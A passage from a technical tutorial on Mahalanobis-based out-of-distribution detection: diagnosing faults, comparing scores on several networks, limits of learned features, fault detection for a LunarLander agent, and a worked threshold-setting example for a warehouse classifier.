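| Scores rise and fall with feature length, or blank images pass | Unequal feature lengths | Length normalization |
| Good on noise, poor on similar new classes | Shared or weak directions drown out class differences | Relative distance, fewer directions or a later layer |
| Good on new classes, poor on scanner changes | The late layer has lost the relevant information, or the relative distance cancels it | An earlier layer or the background distance |
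| Results change greatly with a slightly different ridge | Poorly estimated weak directions | Shrinkage |

These are starting points, because two faults can produce the same symptom. Changing one choice at a time and repeating all the tests shows whether a fix for one shift has worsened the score's performance on another.

### Comparing other scores on the same network

Even a correctly built Gaussian score may not suit a particular network. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on a VGG-13 trained in three ways and on a fine-tuned vision transformer. The known data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 grouped into 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet. On VGG-13, scores based on the class outputs did best for new classes similar to the known ones, and scores based on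 feature geometry did better for distant ones. On the transformer, scores that measure how badly a low-dimensional model reconstructs the features were often among the best.

Mahalanobis++, which computes the Mahalanobis score on normalized features, beat the raw version in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the transformer, but it rarely reached the group of best detectors. With one of the three VGG-13 training methods, the raw Mahalanobis score reached that group for some distant OOD sets.

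The results were different on 47 ImageNet models, each tested with eight OOD sets. Mahalanobis++ was the best of 21 scores for 34% of the model-dataset pairs, more than any other score, while the raw version was best for 6%. On the researchers' error measure, Mahalanobis++ was worse than the best score by 7.2 on average, and the raw version by 16.0. Mahalanobis++ was the best single choice for ViT-B/16, Swin and ConvNeXt models, but not for ResNet-50s.

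Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to use the geometry of a network's training features to predict which detectors would work well. This worked when they moved from VGG-13 to ResNet-18, but on the ImageNet models a random shortlist of the same size did almost as well on average. For now, a builder should run softmax confidence, a nearest-neighbour score and one or two others through the same tests. These detectors reuse the same features and class scores, so comparing them takes little extra computation.

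### When the features lack the answer

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such adjustments cannot fix the underlying problem. A feature-based score measures how unusual an input's features are, but the builder wants to know whether the input comes from a different source. Training a classifier does not require it to learn features that separate its known classes from everything else. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%.

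Li and colleagues measured the problem in larger networks by training a linear classifier on features labelled as ID or OOD. They count the classifier's remaining error as irreducible. This error was more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD, even for the largest version of DINOv2.

They blame much of the remaining error on irrelevant features. When they used the OOD data to choose how many principal components to keep, the Mahalanobis score improved by more than 10 points on average. But the best components for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so no fixed selection suits every shift.

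A one-dimensional example from their paper shows why a perfect density model would not solve this. Suppose ID inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1. Scoring inputs by the true ID density treats values far from zero on either side as unusual, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Ranking larger values as more unusual gives 92.1%, but choosing that rule requires knowing where the OOD inputs lie.

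The objection is correct that no choice of covariance or normalization can restore information that the features lack. But "irreducible" is too strong for the measured error, which applies only to linear classifiers on one layer. Suppose 100 independent features have the same means for ID and OOD inputs, but variances of 1 and 2. No linear classifier can beat 50%, yet the squared distance separates the two groups with an AUROC of about 99.9%. Earlier layers may also hold information that the penultimate layer has lost, as they did for pacemakers. In practice, the linear classifier beat every score that Li and colleagues tried on ImageNet-OOD at each model size, so its result is a useful estimate of how much a better score could gain.

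The best remedy is to give the detector different features. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) studied networks trained on a single kind of image, such as medical scans. Knowing that an image is a scan does not help predict the diagnosis, so training tends to discard that information. At a threshold that accepted 95% of known images, detectors using one such network's features accepted 53% of handwritten digits. A detector using nearest-neighbour distances in DINOv2's features, without further training, accepted only 0.9% of images from other domains, but it also accepted 79.7% of images from new classes in the same domain. The paper therefore uses the pretrained features to reject images from the wrong domain and the classifier's features to look for new classes.

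Li and colleagues' linear classifier is also a useful diagnostic. If it fails on a simulated shift, the builder should try another layer or another network. If it succeeds while the Gaussian score fails, the features contain the information needed to detect the shift, and the builder should look for a leak and then revisit the covariance and the weak directions.

### Agents that act over time

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulation in which an agent has to land a spacecraft and each action affects what it observes next. The Mahalanobis detector fits one Gaussian to the recorded input sequences instead of a network's internal features. The researchers fitted every detector to 30 normal episodes of at most 500 steps, then introduced nine kinds of fault after step 166.

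The Mahalanobis detector had a mean AUROC of 64.9%, compared with 87.4% for a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. It detected a sudden jump in the observations very well (98.1%) and a stuck engine control fairly well (88.9%). Delayed observations are much harder to detect with this kind of score, because each delayed state is ordinary but arrives at the wrong time.

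Mittag and colleagues compared each faulty step with the same step of a normal episode. Otherwise, scores that drift during an episode look like successful detection. When they labelled the later part of fault-free episodes as anomalous, the Mahalanobis detector and four others reached AUROCs between 64% and 68%.

A high AUROC also does not guarantee an early alarm. The next-state model had the best AUROC but took an average of 272 steps out of a possible 334 to raise an alarm, because its threshold was the highest score on held-out normal data. The Mahalanobis detector had a lower AUROC but took 109 steps.

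Successive steps are similar, so they contain less information about the covariance than the same number of independent inputs. If the correlation between steps $k$ apart is $\rho^k$ and the features are Gaussian, $n$ steps are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho^2}{1+\rho^2}$$

independent ones for estimating variances. Thirty episodes of 500 steps give 15,000 vectors. With $\rho = 0.95$, they are worth about 770, and with $\rho = 0.99$, about 150. That is enough for LunarLander's eight state variables but not for a network layer with 512 features. Anything that stays fixed within an episode, such as the lighting, has only 30 independent values however long the episodes are.

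The shortage of independent steps is easy to miss because the covariance matrix may still have an inverse. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage does not correct for it because its formula treats the steps as independent. At $\rho = 0.95$, the formula underestimates the sampling error by a factor of about 20 and shrinks too little. Adding episodes helps more than lengthening them. The builder should also hold out whole episodes, since randomly chosen steps have near-copies in the training data and make the fit look better than it is.

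A threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate per step produces about 25 alarms in a normal 500-step episode. To control alarms per episode, the builder can take the highest score from each held-out episode and set the threshold from those values. With 30 held-out episodes, the lowest per-episode false-alarm rate this method can guarantee is 1 in 31.

### A worked set of decisions

Suppose a warehouse uses a ResNet-18 to sort photographs into 100 product types. Its penultimate layer has 512 features, and it was trained on 500 photographs of each product. The builder has another 10,000 labelled photographs, 100 per product, and wants to detect both new products and a failing camera. The measured values below are invented, but the calculations and the order of decisions are real.

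New products will resemble known ones, so the builder starts with the penultimate layer. Camera noise may be easier to detect in an earlier layer, so the network's second stage, with 128 features, is a candidate for a separate alarm.

The variance-deviation score falls from 0.20 to 0.10 after L2 normalization, which removes differences in feature length. Sampling noise alone would give about 0.004, so the difference is real, and the builder normalizes the features.

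**Covariance.** As with CIFAR-100, 500 images per class are too few for separate matrices with 512 features, so the builder uses a tied matrix.

**Inversion.** The builder subtracts the class means and applies Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which gives a very small $\rho$. Estimation error alone should raise the average squared distance from 512 on training photographs to about 519 on new ones, but the average on 5,000 of the additional photographs is 780. The ratio $r_i$ is about 1.3 in the strong directions and 4 in the weak ones, so the network clusters its training photographs more tightly than new ones, especially in the weak directions. The builder tries $\rho = 0.01$ and $\rho = 0.1$, and keeps 0.1 because it improves detection of several simulated shifts.

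To simulate new products, the builder trains a second network on 90 products and excludes the other ten from both the training and the Gaussian fit. The relative distance beats the plain distance by five points on those ten products, which agrees with published CIFAR-100 results. With 100 classes, the relative distance can still use up to 99 directions.

The relative distance misses mild noise. So does the background distance $D_0$, which the builder tries first as a remedy because it needs no extra computation. A plain distance on the second stage catches mild noise and does not rank blurred photographs as unusually ordinary. The builder therefore uses the relative distance to detect new products and the second-stage distance to detect camera faults.

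**Threshold.** The builder wants at most 5% false alarms in total, so each of the two alarms gets 2.5%. With 5,000 held-out scores, each threshold is the score at position $\lceil 5001 \times 0.975 \rceil = 4876$. Of the other 5,000 photographs, which played no part in any choice, about 125 to 250 should trigger an alarm, depending on how often the two alarms coincide. More than about 290 would point to a mistake. Each product has 50 photographs in this set, so the builder checks any product with nine or more alarms before using the detector.
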